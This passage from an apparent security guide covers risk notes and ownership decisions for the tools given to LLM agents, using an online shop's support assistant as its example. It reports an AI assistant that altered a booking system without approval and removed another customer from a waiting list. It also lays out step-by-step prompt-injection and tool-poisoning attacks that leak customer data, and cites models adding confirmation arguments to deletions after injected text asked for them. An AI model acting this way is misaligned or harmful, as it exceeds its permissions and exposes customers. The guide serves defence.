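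The order is a judgement that no study has tested. It reduces approval prompts because each limit in the second step removes a reason to ask. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated environment, cut prompts by 84%. A badly configured sandbox would remove the prompts without providing the protection.

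For the online shop, refunds suit approval because there are few of them and staff can compare the amount with the order before any money moves. Staff can't reliably tell whether a long web address contains customer data, so the shop uses the narrower get_tracking tool instead of asking them to approve opening arbitrary addresses.

The staff member who checks each draft reply is also an approver, and may be less careful by the fiftieth draft of the day. The shop should therefore rely on the limits in its code for security, and leave staff to judge whether the answer is right.

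## What should a risk note say before a tool is added?

Before the team adds a tool, it writes a short risk note recording what the tool exposes, what limits it and who accepts the remaining risk. The note also gives the reason for the limits, because they are easy to remove by accident. For example, the online shop's assistant has a draft_reply tool with no recipient field, so a reply can go only to the customer who wrote the ticket. An engineer who doesn't know this reason might add a recipient field so that staff can copy in a courier.

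Writing the note before launch also forces a decision about the tool while it is still easy to refuse. Once staff are used to having the tool, anyone who wants it gone has to justify removing it by pointing to an attack that hasn't happened.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a hypothetical case in which an organisation checks an agent's permissions only at launch. The agent handles procurement and has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. A review date in the risk note would at least have given someone a reason to reconsider the permissions.

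### What published guidance asks for

OpenAI uses three measures to compare agent deployments. The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can contact. The effective blast radius is the harm that the enforced limits still allow. The maximum completed effect is the worst result possible before another independent decision.

These measures can change separately. The shop assistant's reachable surface is the open ticket, the public help pages, one customer's orders and a draft. Its effective blast radius includes a false delivery date, a comment that misleads staff and a link to a fraudulent site. Its maximum completed effect is a misleading draft, because a staff member decides whether to send it. If the shop let the assistant send replies overnight, the assistant's reachable surface would barely grow, but its maximum completed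 effect would become a fraudulent message in a customer's inbox.

OpenAI also asks which low-trust inputs can influence the agent's plan or choice of tools, and which independent boundary limits the effect if the agent is mistaken or manipulated. In its example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and the agent reads instructions in the repository to install unapproved software and turn off a security test. The repository's rules should block both changes, and the agent's permissions let it propose a fix but not merge it. The agent may still waste time or propose something harmful, but nothing reaches production. Telling the agent to be careful would not be an independent boundary, because a successful injection overrides that instruction.

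OpenAI advises companies to list each tool's owner, its expected effect and the deployments that may use it. Before extending an agent's reach, they should also document credible abuse scenarios, the inputs that can influence the agent and the sensitive actions that need approval. OpenAI also suggests a bill of materials, such as OWASP's AIBOM, to document the software behind an agent. This helps establish where the software came from, but an attacker can still misuse genuine software.

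The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a list of approved tools and versions, clear ownership of risks, and a classification of agent actions by "potential impact, likelihood and reversibility". It also advises organisations to include a component only if its owner fully understands and accepts the risks, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The shop's assistant is already a doubtful case because it reads customers' personal details.

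Neither document contains a form that a team can fill in for a single tool.

### A one-page form

The form below combines these recommendations. The choice of nine fields is a judgement, as are the parts marked as such in the last column. None of the guidance includes a test of whether writing such notes prevents attacks.

| Field | What to write | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Job served | The feature's job and the step that needs this tool | OpenAI asks for a business purpose; naming the step is a judgement |
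| Operations and data | Everything the tool and its credential allow, what comes back and which destinations the tool can contact | OpenAI |
| Who can write to the result | The people and systems that can put text in each returned field | OpenAI asks about low-trust inputs; going field by field is a judgement |
| What an attacker could do | The worst sequence of calls those people could cause | OpenAI |
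| Combination | What becomes possible alongside the existing tools | OpenAI and Meta |
| Enforced limits | Each limit and the component that enforces it | OpenAI |
| Tests | What the team tried, on which version, and what happened | OpenAI; recording the version is a judgement |
| Remaining risk | The worst completed effect, whether anyone can undo it, and how exposed the tool is | OpenAI and the Australian Signals Directorate; the rating method is a judgement |
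| Owner, decision and review | A name, the decision, the events that reopen it and a date | OpenAI and the Australian Signals Directorate; the fixed date is a judgement |

If the author can't name the step that needs the tool, the team can stop there and leave the tool out. A general goal such as "better answers" doesn't count as a step.

For operations and data, the note's author should check the credential as well as the tool's description, because several of the connectors that Zhu and colleagues examined had scopes that allowed more than their descriptions stated. The note should also list destinations, since a tool that only reads may still contact an outside server to do it.

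The next field should name the people who could be the attacker. "The customer, and anyone whose message the customer pastes into the ticket" is more useful than "external content", which is too vague to identify them. The note's author then assumes that one of these people controls the text completely and that the model follows any instructions in it, and lists the tool calls that would result. An entry such as "prompt injection possible" is useless because it applies to almost every tool.

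The combination field applies the Rule of Two to the whole set of tools. Whoever fills it in should also recheck older notes, because a new tool can make them wrong. For example, the note for get_order might correctly state that a customer's purchases can appear only in a draft that staff check. That stops being true when the assistant gains any tool that contacts the outside world.

### Limits that exist only on paper

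A risk note is most likely to be wrong in its enforced-limits field, and confirmation prompts are a good example. An MCP server can ask the user to confirm a dangerous call, but only through the host, which is the application that runs the agent. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a database server whose tool for deleting a whole database asks for confirmation through the host. If the host can't pass on the question, the tool deletes the database without asking. Several popular hosts and toolkits, including Cline and the OpenAI Agents SDK, neither pass on such questions by default nor ask the user themselves before MCP calls. If a product behaves this way, a note that lists the server's confirmation prompt as an enforced limit would be wrong, even though the server is written to ask.

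Confirmation steps are often missing in both servers and applications. From a sample of 1,000 code repositories in the official MCP registry, Yao and colleagues estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation (95% interval 82% to 95%). They also found that 16 of the 25 open-source applications they examined had no approval step by default. A team should therefore assume that users won't be asked for approval unless it has seen the approval prompt appear in its own product.

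Some servers instead require the call to include an argument such as `confirm=true`. This isn't an enforced limit if the model can supply the argument. The researchers tested this on a tool for deleting notes, using four toolkits and five low-cost models. Text in the list of notes told the agent to delete a note the user wanted to keep. In the runs where this text didn't mention the confirmation argument, the models attempted 169 deletions, and 127 succeeded because the model added the argument itself. One of the five models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, didn't attempt the deletion in any version of the test.

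Tests for the note should therefore include calls that bypass the model. For get_order, an engineer can call the tool directly with another customer's order number and check that it returns nothing. If the code is right, the tool will pass this test whichever model the feature uses. The team should also put hostile text in a field that a real attacker could write to and watch what the agent does. This result depends on the model, so the note should record the model's version and the number of attempts. A successful ordinary request shows only that the tool works, so it can't replace either test.

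A scheduled review catches slow changes, but some events should prompt an immediate review of the note. OpenAI lists new tools, data access, autonomy and execution environments as such events, and warns that an update can give a read-only connector a new write action or destination. In the July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) allows a server's list of tools to change. Servers that support change notifications should send one to subscribed applications when this happens, and a team can conveniently use it to trigger a review.

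### Rating a risk without knowing its probability

A team filling in the remaining-risk field doesn't know how often an injection would succeed against its feature, or how many people will try. The single-attempt success rates in the published tests described earlier range from 0.2% for Claude Opus 5 on one benchmark to 17.8% for Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface. If the shop's assistant reads between 10 and 1,000 hostile texts a year, the expected number of successful injections ranges from 0.02 a year, or one every 50 years, to 178 a year, or about one every two days. Neither rate comes from a support assistant, so even this range could be wrong.

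Many organisations score risks by rating likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two. The table applies that method to two changes the shop might make.

| Change | Likelihood | Impact | Score | Worst completed effect | Can the shop undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search help pages that are sometimes out of date | 4 | 1 | 4 | A draft quotes last year's returns policy | Yes, staff correct the draft |
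| Add fetch_url | 1 | 4 | 4 | A stranger receives a customer's personal details | No |

The scores are equal, but a staff member can fix one problem by correcting a sentence, while the other is permanent. The likelihood of 1 for fetch_url is also a guess, based on nobody having attacked the assistant so far. That is a poor guide because granting the tool would make the assistant a more attractive target. If the team later switches to a weaker model, the score will be out of date even though the form still looks complete.

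A more useful rating leaves the unknown probability out of the calculation:

1. Assume that the injection succeeds and the model does whatever the attacker's text asks.
2. Count only the limits that still hold in that case.
3. Describe the worst completed effect and rate it as minor, serious or severe.
4. Record whether the company could undo the effect and how it would notice it.
5. Record separately how exposed the tool is.

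For the shop, a minor effect is one that staff fix in their normal work, such as a bad draft. A serious effect harms a customer or costs a limited amount of money, and a severe one harms many customers or stops the business. Every company will draw these lines differently. It is more important that the note describes the effect in words, so that a reader who disagrees with the rating can see the reason for it.

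OpenAI's checklist for security chiefs is close to this method. It ranks deployments by what they can affect, which actions can complete without another decision and how hard the effects are to reverse, but not by likelihood.

Undoing an action doesn't always undo its consequences, so a risk note should assess reversibility carefully. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent with a €1,500 budget that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. It can cancel the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. In another example, a company successfully withdraws an offer, but a supplier has already acted on it, and that action still stands. Similarly, deleting a leaked copy doesn't make its reader forget it. An effect that nobody notices is also irreversible in practice, even if the software can undo it.

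The note should record exposure, which is the part of likelihood that a team can observe. Exposure is open if anyone can write text that reaches the agent, limited if only known outsiders such as a courier can, and internal if only staff can and they don't paste in text from elsewhere. The note should also say how often the agent reads that text and whether an attacker could see the result and try again. These facts help a team decide what to fix first and how much to test, but a severe effect should still be rated severe even if an attack seems unlikely.

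When every source in a session is internal, there is no obvious attacker, so the note's author should instead consider what the agent could do by mistake. The note should also include evidence that the sources are internal. For the shop's help pages, that might be a list of the people who can edit them.

This method may lead teams to refuse useful tools because of attacks that never come. The Australian Signals Directorate includes likelihood in its classification, and it belongs there for ordinary mistakes. The shop can count how often drafts quote the wrong policy and decide whether the rate is acceptable. It can't estimate attacks the same way, because attackers choose when to act. The method is also less strict than it sounds, because the worst effect of most tools is minor once the team has narrowed them. Where the effect remains serious but exposure is limited, an owner may still reasonably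 accept the risk, and the note records what they accepted.

### The note for fetch_url

Customers often ask the shop where their parcel is, and the order record doesn't always contain the answer. Suppose an engineer suggests giving the assistant fetch_url so that it can open the courier's tracking page. The table compares a weak risk note for this tool with a strong one.

| Field | Weak note | Strong note |
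|---|---|---|
| Job served | Better answers about deliveries | Draft replies to customers about their own orders. The step is finding a parcel's latest status. |
| Operations and data | Reads web pages | Opens any address the model writes and returns the page's text. The address can carry data out. Pages inside the shop's own network may also be within reach. |
| Who can write to the result | Couriers | Anyone with a website. A customer may paste in a link from a fake delivery message. |
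| What an attacker could do | Prompt injection is possible | A fake tracking page tells the agent to open another address that contains the customer's purchases and personal details from the ticket. |
| Combination | No problems with existing tools | read_ticket and get_order supply private data. fetch_url adds untrusted pages and a way out. The get_order note would no longer be correct. |
| Enforced limits | The prompt allows only courier sites, and staff check every draft | None that stops the leak. The request leaves before staff see the draft. |
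| Tests | Worked for five parcels | No injection tests. A low success rate would not change the decision. |
| Remaining risk | Low: likelihood 1 × impact 4 = 4 | Serious: a stranger gets a customer's details. Irreversible and hard to notice. Exposure is open. |
| Owner, decision and review | Support team, approved | Head of support. Refused; build get_tracking instead. Review if a courier has no tracking service that software can query, or on 1 April 2027. |

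Most of the weak note describes the tool accurately as it works on an ordinary day. Its worst mistake is to count the staff check as protection against a leak. An attack would get past that check as follows:

1. A criminal sends one of the shop's customers a fake delivery message with a link.
2. The customer pastes the message into a support ticket and asks whether it is genuine.
3. The assistant reads the ticket, looks up the customer's order and opens the link.
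4. The page contains an instruction to "confirm the parcel" by opening a second address that includes the order details.
5. The assistant opens that address, and the criminal's server records the details.
6. The assistant drafts a polite reply, and a staff member finds nothing wrong with it.

Without fetch_url, the shop's limits stop this attack. The assistant can read the pasted message, but it can't open the link or send anything to the criminal. At worst, it drafts a reply wrongly telling the customer that the message is genuine, and staff have a chance to correct it. With fetch_url, the attack could leak information before anyone has a chance to step in.

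The engineer could keep the tool but limit it to couriers' websites. This would help if ordinary code enforced the limit, because the tool couldn't open the fake page. But the model would still write the rest of the address, and the tool would still return whole pages of text. The code would also have to block redirects from those sites to other addresses. The shop needs only a parcel's status, so it can avoid these problems by using a narrower tool.

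The replacement is get_tracking, the courier lookup described earlier. It accepts only a tracking number, which code copies from the order on the open ticket. The earlier version could still pass on an injection in the courier's text, so the shop now has the tool return only an expected date and a status from a fixed list, such as "out for delivery".

This tool needs its own note, but its risk is much lower. The worst a successful attack could do is put a wrong status in a draft, which staff can correct. Only the courier, or someone who breaks into its systems, could put malicious text in the tool's responses. Before release, the shop should test without the model that the tool refuses a request with a tracking number from another order, discards an extra sentence in a response's status field, and does not follow a redirect to another site.

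The shop loses some detail by using a fixed list of statuses. A courier's page may explain that the driver left the parcel with a neighbour, but the status can't include the neighbour's house number, so staff will have to open the page themselves. The shop's engineers will also have to maintain a separate lookup for each courier.

### Tool annotations as partial notes

MCP lets a server attach a few machine-readable labels, called annotations, to each tool. They cover a small part of what belongs in a risk note. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog explains the four annotations that concern risk and the cautious values an application should assume when they are missing.

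| Annotation | Question | Answer assumed if missing | Honest answer for fetch_url |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | Yes |
| destructiveHint | If it changes things, can it destroy them as well as add to them? | Yes | Not applicable |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No | Usually yes |
| openWorldHint | Does it deal with outside systems or people? | Yes | Yes |

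An application can use these labels to decide when to ask the user for approval. It might skip that step for a read-only tool and show a warning before a destructive one. A policy check can also combine the labels with other information, for example to block open-world tools in a session that has read private data.

The server writes its own labels, so a malicious server can label a tool read-only and have it delete files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised this problem when reviewing the original proposal and wondered how an application could use a flag it can't trust. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint. The specification now requires applications to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The documentation for MCP's C# toolkit, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, applies the same caution to a tool's title.

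Developers can also describe their tools incorrectly by mistake. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) examines tools whose descriptions don't match their code, and warns developers against claiming functions they haven't built. It recommends that applications check tools before offering them to a model. A team can also check a tool's annotations by comparing them with the code and the credential's scopes.

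Many servers don't label their tools. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found that 58.8% of 2,766 tools in a random sample from the registry had no labels, and that each server labelled either all of its tools or none. Trofimov and Novikov, who counted annotations on 98,291 tools from servers they could reach, describe the labels as widely used, so how common they appear to be depends on the sample. They also find the labels too coarse to express what software needs to know to recover from a failed task. Someone writing a risk note can't fill in the reversibility part from these labels.

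Accurate labels have no effect if the application ignores them, and most do. In 39 of the 41 hosts that Yao and colleagues examined, labelling a tool as destructive didn't change whether the user had to approve a call. When they paired destructive tools from their sample with the 25 applications, 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced human approval by default. That share would fall to 5.4% if every application required approval for every tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive.

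That 5.4% consists of destructive tools whose own labels make them look safe. The true share is probably higher, because the software that picked out tools for the study missed many destructive ones. With those added, the figure for all 41 hosts was at least 10.6%. For tools that turned out not to be destructive, the stricter default would also raise the share of application pairs in which the user has to answer a prompt, from 32.5% to 82.6%.

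According to the MCP post, annotations also describe one tool at a time, so they can't show how risky a tool is in combination with others. GitHub and OpenAI have worked on a proposal for trust and sensitivity labels, but it was still a draft in March 2026. Meta suggests that tools could declare which of the Rule of Two's properties they involve. Such labels would help software check combinations, but labels from an outside server would still be that server's own claims.

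It is sensible to accept annotations that warn of a risk but check those that suggest a tool is safe. If a server labels a tool destructive, the note's author can copy that into the note, but someone should confirm a "read-only" label from the code or the credential. The team's software can also save the labels at the time of the decision and reopen the note if they change. Labels deserve more trust when the company runs the server itself, because its engineers can set them from the finished note.

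Even a correct label can lead to the wrong decision. The fetch_url tool is correctly labeled read-only because opening a web page changes nothing. But if an application skips the approval prompt for read-only tools, an agent could use fetch_url to send out a customer's details in the URL without approval.

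## Who decides, and when is the decision reopened?

The weak risk note for fetch_url ended with "Support team, approved". If the tool later leaked a customer's address, nobody in particular would have to explain why the assistant had the tool. The strong note named the head of support, but the head of support can't tell whether the engineers' limits work, or whether the tool is dangerous in combination with the assistant's other tools. Several people have to contribute to the decision, and the company should settle in advance who does what.

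### What the Five Eyes agencies advise

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance is a joint work by six agencies from the five countries of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance. CISA (2026), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May. The guidance sorts the risks of agents into five groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure and accountability.

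On privilege, they warn that designers often give agents too much access at the start. For example, a calendar bot may be able to read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. In one hypothetical case, an agent that installs security updates can write to the whole file system. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

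In the accountability example, several agents share a job, such as approving payments. One plans, another looks up records and a third makes the payment. If they pay the wrong amount, investigators must piece together separate logs and may never establish which component or design choice caused the error. The agencies advise organisations to state in policy who is legally accountable and who owns the risk. They also want designers or operators, never the agent itself, to decide which actions need a person's approval.

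The agencies recommend handling agents within existing security processes, so a company that already reviews new software could review an agent's access to tools the same way. Their advice is addressed to developers, vendors and operators, and leaves each company to divide the work among its own teams. The agencies illustrate the advice with hypothetical scenarios and don't present measurements of how well it works.

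Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority launched its framework for agents in January 2026. The framework recommends allocating responsibilities across decision makers, product teams and cybersecurity teams, according to Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*.

### A division of work

A company could divide the work among five roles:

- **Product** states the feature's job and what the feature loses without the tool.
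- **Engineering** builds the narrow version, enforces and tests its limits, and keeps the logs.
- **Security** sets the rules on combinations, reviews grants above a stated impact and can disable any tool.
- **The data owner**, who is responsible for a particular store of records, decides which of them an agent may read.
- **The risk owner**, a named person, accepts the risk that remains.

The risk owner should have the power to refuse the tool and bear some of the consequences if it goes wrong. At the shop, the risk owner is the head of support. An engineer can judge whether a limit works but shouldn't decide alone how much risk to customers is worth taking for faster replies.

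The data owner may notice problems that the feature's team would miss. For example, the shop's operations manager might know that delivery instructions sometimes contain door codes. Agentic AI Foundation's *How Uber Runs 60,000 AI Agent Tasks Per Week With MCP* describes a similar role for the teams behind internal services at Uber, the ride-hailing company. A central system turns more than 10,000 service interfaces into tool descriptions, but each service's owners control which tools agents can use.

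| Step | Who does it | Who must agree | Who needs to know | Published support for the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the job and the loss without the tool | Product | Risk owner | Engineering, security | Partial |
| Choose the records and fields | Data owner | Nobody else | Product, engineering | Partial |
| Build the narrow tool and test its limits | Engineering | Data owner, on the fields returned | Product | Yes |
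| Check it alongside the feature's other tools | Engineering, using security's rules | Security, if the effect could be serious or severe | Risk owner | Yes |
| Accept the remaining risk | Risk owner | Security, if the effect could be serious or severe | Everyone above | Yes |
| Add the tool to the inventory | Engineering | Nobody else | Security, data owner | Yes |
| Expand its access or autonomy | Product asks | The same people as for a new tool | Staff who use the feature | Yes |
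| Disable it in an emergency | Security or the engineer on call | Nobody else | Risk owner, product | Yes |
| Restore it | Engineering | Risk owner and security | Staff who use the feature | Partial |

Most of the support for this section comes from OpenAI, which advises companies to give each deployment an accountable owner, keep an inventory, require a check before expanding an agent's reach, and have a way to disable a risky tool in an emergency. The assignment of steps to teams and the rules about who must agree are proposals.

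Disabling a tool requires nobody's agreement because delay can cause harm, and the company can usually restore the tool later. Approving a tool deserves more care because a leak may be permanent.

### What the platform provider is responsible for

A company that uses another company's platform shares some of this work with the platform provider. OpenAI, for example, divides the responsibilities according to who runs each part of the system.

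| Arrangement | The provider's part | The company's part |
|---|---|---|
| The company runs the agent | Runs the model and processes the data sent to it | Where the agent runs, its credentials and its access controls |
| The provider runs the agent | Often the security of the service, its infrastructure and the separation of customers | Who may use the agent, what it may access and when it needs approval |
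| Each runs some components | The components it operates | The components it operates, including a connector on its own network that a remote agent calls |

According to OpenAI, a platform that stores credentials is responsible for protecting them and enforcing the access they give. The customer remains responsible for limiting and checking that access. A customer who grants access to a whole mailbox can therefore be exposed even if the platform stores the token securely.

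OpenAI is a provider and has an interest in how this division is made, so a company should treat the division as a starting point for its contract. The law firm CMS notes in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* that Singapore's framework advises organisations to clarify how they share risks and obligations with outside parties such as model developers.

In another of the Five Eyes scenarios, a company's agent sorts support tickets and looks up accounts. The company adds a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and grants it broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component and can then use sensitive account functions, because the agent relies on stored authorisation decisions instead of checking each request. The attacker then reaches neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

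Uber applies stricter checks to outside MCP servers than to its own. For a vendor's connector, a team should ask which logs it will receive, how the vendor announces new actions, and how quickly the vendor can cut off access. If the vendor can't demonstrate a limit, the team should record that limit as missing in the risk note. The team can often add the limit itself by writing a small tool that calls the vendor's service for only one operation.

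### Reviewing every tool or approving classes in advance

The simplest policy is for one central team to review every tool. At Cloudflare, an employee who wants to connect an internal system to agents first gets approval from an AI governance team. The employee then copies a server template that includes logging and blocks write operations by default (Cloudflare, *Scaling MCP adoption*, 2026). Setting up the server takes minutes, but Cloudflare doesn't say how long approval takes.

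Cloudflare has since added a system that assigns each tool to one of four classes. Roe-Meschke and Johnson, in *WriteGuard*, describe them as follows:

- **Read only** covers searching or viewing. In their example, the call passes through unchanged.
- **Minimal impact** covers small changes such as marking a notification as read.
- **Contained write** covers actions such as commenting on a proposed code change. The system labels the comment as an agent's work and logs it.
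- **Critical** covers actions such as bulk deletion or merging code. Cloudflare disabled the merging tool for agents because a merge usually triggers a deployment.

Cloudflare started with read-only servers and added write access after employees asked for it. It now connects 27 servers, up from 13 in April. Both posts promote Cloudflare products, but they describe rules the company applies to its own staff.

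When connections are sorted into risk classes, most requests can go ahead without waiting for review. In Microsoft's example, an internal customer support team chose a pre-approved connector for reading case histories and had a first version running before lunch. Riskier connections need a named service owner, security and privacy reviews, and an assessment under the company's responsible-AI rules.

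Long waits encourage people to avoid the approval process. The Agentic AI Foundation imagines an engineer who installs an MCP server from a web search without asking anyone. Three weeks later, the security team finds that code and passwords have leaked, and there is no log to show how. Help Net Security cites 2025 IBM research which found that breaches cost an average of $670,000 more at organisations with a lot of unapproved AI. This doesn't show that slow reviews were to blame, because companies that don't know which AI their staff use may also have weak security in general.

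Pre-approved classes can miss both dangerous tools and dangerous combinations of tools. Cloudflare's classes rank tools mainly by what they change, so they would probably miss the danger of fetch_url, just as MCP's read-only label does. Classes can miss combinations because each tool is classified separately. Amazon's central registry labels MCP servers with the three properties of Willison's lethal trifecta, then automatically scans each agent's configuration for dangerous combinations. James Hood of AWS explained this process at a developer conference covered in Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Is Now Enterprise Infrastructure* (2026).

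The shop could define its classes by data and destination as well as by effect:

| Class | Example | Who approves a new tool |
|---|---|---|
| Reads public information within the shop's systems | search_help_pages | Engineering, which records it |
| Reads fixed fields about the customer on the open ticket | get_order | Data owner and risk owner |
| Saves something for staff to check | draft_reply | Risk owner |
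| Sends an outside service a request built entirely by code | get_tracking | Data owner and risk owner |
| Sends data the model chose, moves money, deletes records, runs code or reads without fixed limits | fetch_url, issue_refund, run_sql | Risk owner, after a security review |

A tool should pass a test before it enters a class. For the second class, the test is that a request for another customer's order returns nothing. Software should also check the feature's whole set of tools, and refer the request to security if the new tool adds a Rule of Two property or a new way for data to leave. The central team can then spend its time on unusual requests. This is a proposal, and none of the companies above has published a comparison of incidents under the two approaches.

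### Disagreements, deadlines and small teams

When product and security disagree, they should first look for a narrower tool, as the shop did when it chose get_tracking over fetch_url. If no such tool exists and the worst effect is minor, the risk owner can decide. If the worst effect is serious or severe, the table requires both the risk owner and security to agree, and the feature doesn't get the tool unless they do.

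The product team can appeal to an executive above both product and security, who would have to sign the risk note personally, so that neither team wins by default. Security teams have a reason to refuse access because they get blamed for incidents but rarely for a feature that never launched. Product teams often have the opposite incentive.

Under a deadline, the team can launch without the tool and have staff do that step by hand. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends deploying agents in phases, expanding their access and autonomy over time and rolling both back after failures. If the feature can't work without the tool, the risk owner can approve it for a fixed period. OpenAI also prefers time-limited grants to standing ones. The credential itself should expire on the agreed date, because people forget calendar reminders. A temporary grant doesn't suit a tool that could cause irreversible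 harm, because even a short grant may give an attacker enough time.

In a very small company, one person may be the product manager, the engineer and the security team. Writing the risk note still helps, but nobody independent checks it, so that person should leave out tools with severe effects and prefer limits that another company enforces, such as a mail service's read-only scope. A colleague who deals with customers could be the risk owner. The Five Eyes agencies recommend regular third-party reviews of systems with high privileges. A small company could ask an outside engineer to spend a day trying to get past the agent's limits.

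### Keeping an inventory and removing unused tools

A team needs an inventory so that it doesn't forget to review a tool. The inventory should list each tool's owner, credential, approved version and expected effect, along with the features that use it. It should also list the features that read each data source. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends comparing a trusted registry with the agents that are running, and denying access to any unregistered agent or key.

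Cloudflare looks for unregistered tools by searching its network traffic for known MCP addresses, typical web paths and phrases that MCP messages contain, such as the command for listing a server's tools. These searches find remote servers but could miss one that runs entirely on an employee's laptop. Microsoft aims to combine data from laptops, code repositories, development tools and the gateway that MCP calls pass through. When staff connect to an unapproved server, they get a polite message explaining how to register it.

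Microsoft also records when it last saw each server and retires old entries. An injection can still make the model call a tool that the feature no longer uses. A team might review any tool that has gone 90 days without a call, though the right period is a matter of judgement and some tools are needed only once a year. Removing a tool should include revoking its credential, because anyone who finds the credential can still use it after engineers take the tool off the model's list.

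### What should reopen a grant?

| Event | Example at the shop | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| A server adds an action or changes a description | A courier's server adds a way to redirect parcels | The tool's text, operations and credential |
| The feature gains another tool | fetch_url joins get_order | Every note that assumed data had no way out |
| New people can write to a data source | Customers can comment on help pages | Which text is untrusted |
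| The agent gains autonomy | Replies go out overnight without a staff check | The maximum completed effect |
| An incident occurs | A ticket makes the assistant draft a fraudulent link | The limits that failed and other features that rely on them |

Giving someone new write access to a source is probably the easiest of these events to miss, because the agent itself doesn't change. Whoever turns on comments for the help pages may not know that an agent reads them. The inventory should therefore list which agents read each source, and the data owner should check it before changing who can write to that source.

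Software can detect the first two events and start some of the checks. In an interview with Help Net Security, Thakker recommends running automated tests of known attacks every time someone adds a tool or connector. The tests would check, for example, whether the agent can read its own credentials or reach a host that isn't on its list.

An incident can happen without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted an ABC News report from August about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system without approval to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo this. Any team whose agent makes bookings would have good reason to reopen its risk note after reading that report. OpenAI's definition of an incident also covers near misses, meaning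 failures that could plausibly have caused an unauthorised effect.

### Tool poisoning and changed descriptions

Some changes to a tool are attacks in themselves. Because the prompt includes every tool's description, anyone who controls one can put text in front of the model. An attack that exploits this is a form of tool poisoning. Suppose the shop had connected a courier's MCP server directly, and its tracking tool had a free-text field for a reference:

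1. The shop reviews the tool, whose description says that it returns a parcel's status, and approves it.
2. An attacker breaks into the courier's server and adds a sentence to the description. It tells the model to put the customer's purchases in the reference field.
3. The shop's application downloads the new description and includes it in the prompt.
4. The model follows the added sentence the next time it looks up a parcel, and the attacker collects the data from the server.

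The attacker doesn't need to send an email or submit a ticket, because the poisoned description reaches every session that loads the tool. The attacker could also use the description to instruct the model to misuse a different tool, even if the poisoned one never runs. The shop's own get_tracking tool avoids this attack because code fills in the tracking number and the shop's engineers wrote the tool's description.

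A misleading description can steer the model's choice of tools. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, and recommends writing tool descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language. Attackers can also publish malicious tools under names similar to those of legitimate ones.

To catch changes, software can save a tool's approved name, description and arguments, and compare them with what the server sends at each connection. Microsoft does this and says it blocks the call if they differ. It is also working towards pausing a changed tool's high-risk actions and resuming them automatically once a reviewer approves the change. This limits the disruption when a vendor only fixes a spelling mistake. But a poisoned description can do harm even if its own tool is low-risk, so the model shouldn't see the new text until someone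 has read it.

The comparison can't detect new code behind an unchanged description. If the company runs the server itself, it can pin the approved version. If a vendor runs the server remotely, the company has to rely on a narrow credential and restrictions on what the tool can send. The comparison also can't detect a description that was deceptive from the start, so someone still has to read the description carefully before the first approval.

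### Stopping an agent and revoking its access

OpenAI warns that, when something goes wrong, stopping an agent's work and revoking the authority behind it are separate operations. Ending a task may leave another service with a valid token, and revoking a credential doesn't stop work already under way. For example, if an agent has handed a mail service a batch of 500 messages, the service may continue to send them after an engineer stops the agent. If the engineer only revokes the agent's token, the agent may still be running with other credentials.

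| Action | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | New steps in that run | Jobs at other services, and anyone using a stolen token |
| Revoke its credentials | New requests that use them, once every service recognises the change | Jobs already accepted, and access through other credentials |
| Disable the tool | Calls to it from every feature | Other tools that reach the same service |
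| Block outbound traffic | Further leaks through the blocked connections | Harm inside the company's own systems |

Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend taking all these steps at once, and also restricting access to data and increasing logging. They would let software suspend an agent automatically when it crosses a set limit. Microsoft describes a more gradual response that blocks destructive actions but allows reading. This keeps more of the feature working but is a poor choice if the agent may be leaking what it reads.

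Responders can limit their action to the faulty agent only if they know which agent it is. Roe-Meschke and Johnson imagine an engineer, Joe, whose background agents close thousands of tickets in an afternoon. Joe is also closing tickets by hand, and the ticketing system records everything under his name, so finding the faulty agent takes half an hour. Cloudflare still has agents use the employee's permissions, but it now adds a label for each agent session. Under Thakker's approach, every agent has its own identity, so responders can revoke an agent's access without locking Joe out.

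OpenAI advises writing down, before an incident, who responds, how they stop unsafe work and what has to happen before the agent can resume. Thakker proposes a training exercise in which staff learn of a slow leak one clue at a time. They have to work out whether they can stop the agent without shutting down customer support, who makes that decision and how quickly.

He would then ask them how they know the attack is over. An injection may have made the agent save an instruction in its memory, a shared configuration file or a reply template, and the agent would read it in the next session and resume the attack. Recovery therefore includes checking everything the agent could write to. The shop's assistant keeps no memory and can save only drafts, so its staff would have little to check. They would have far more to check if it could edit the whole company wiki.
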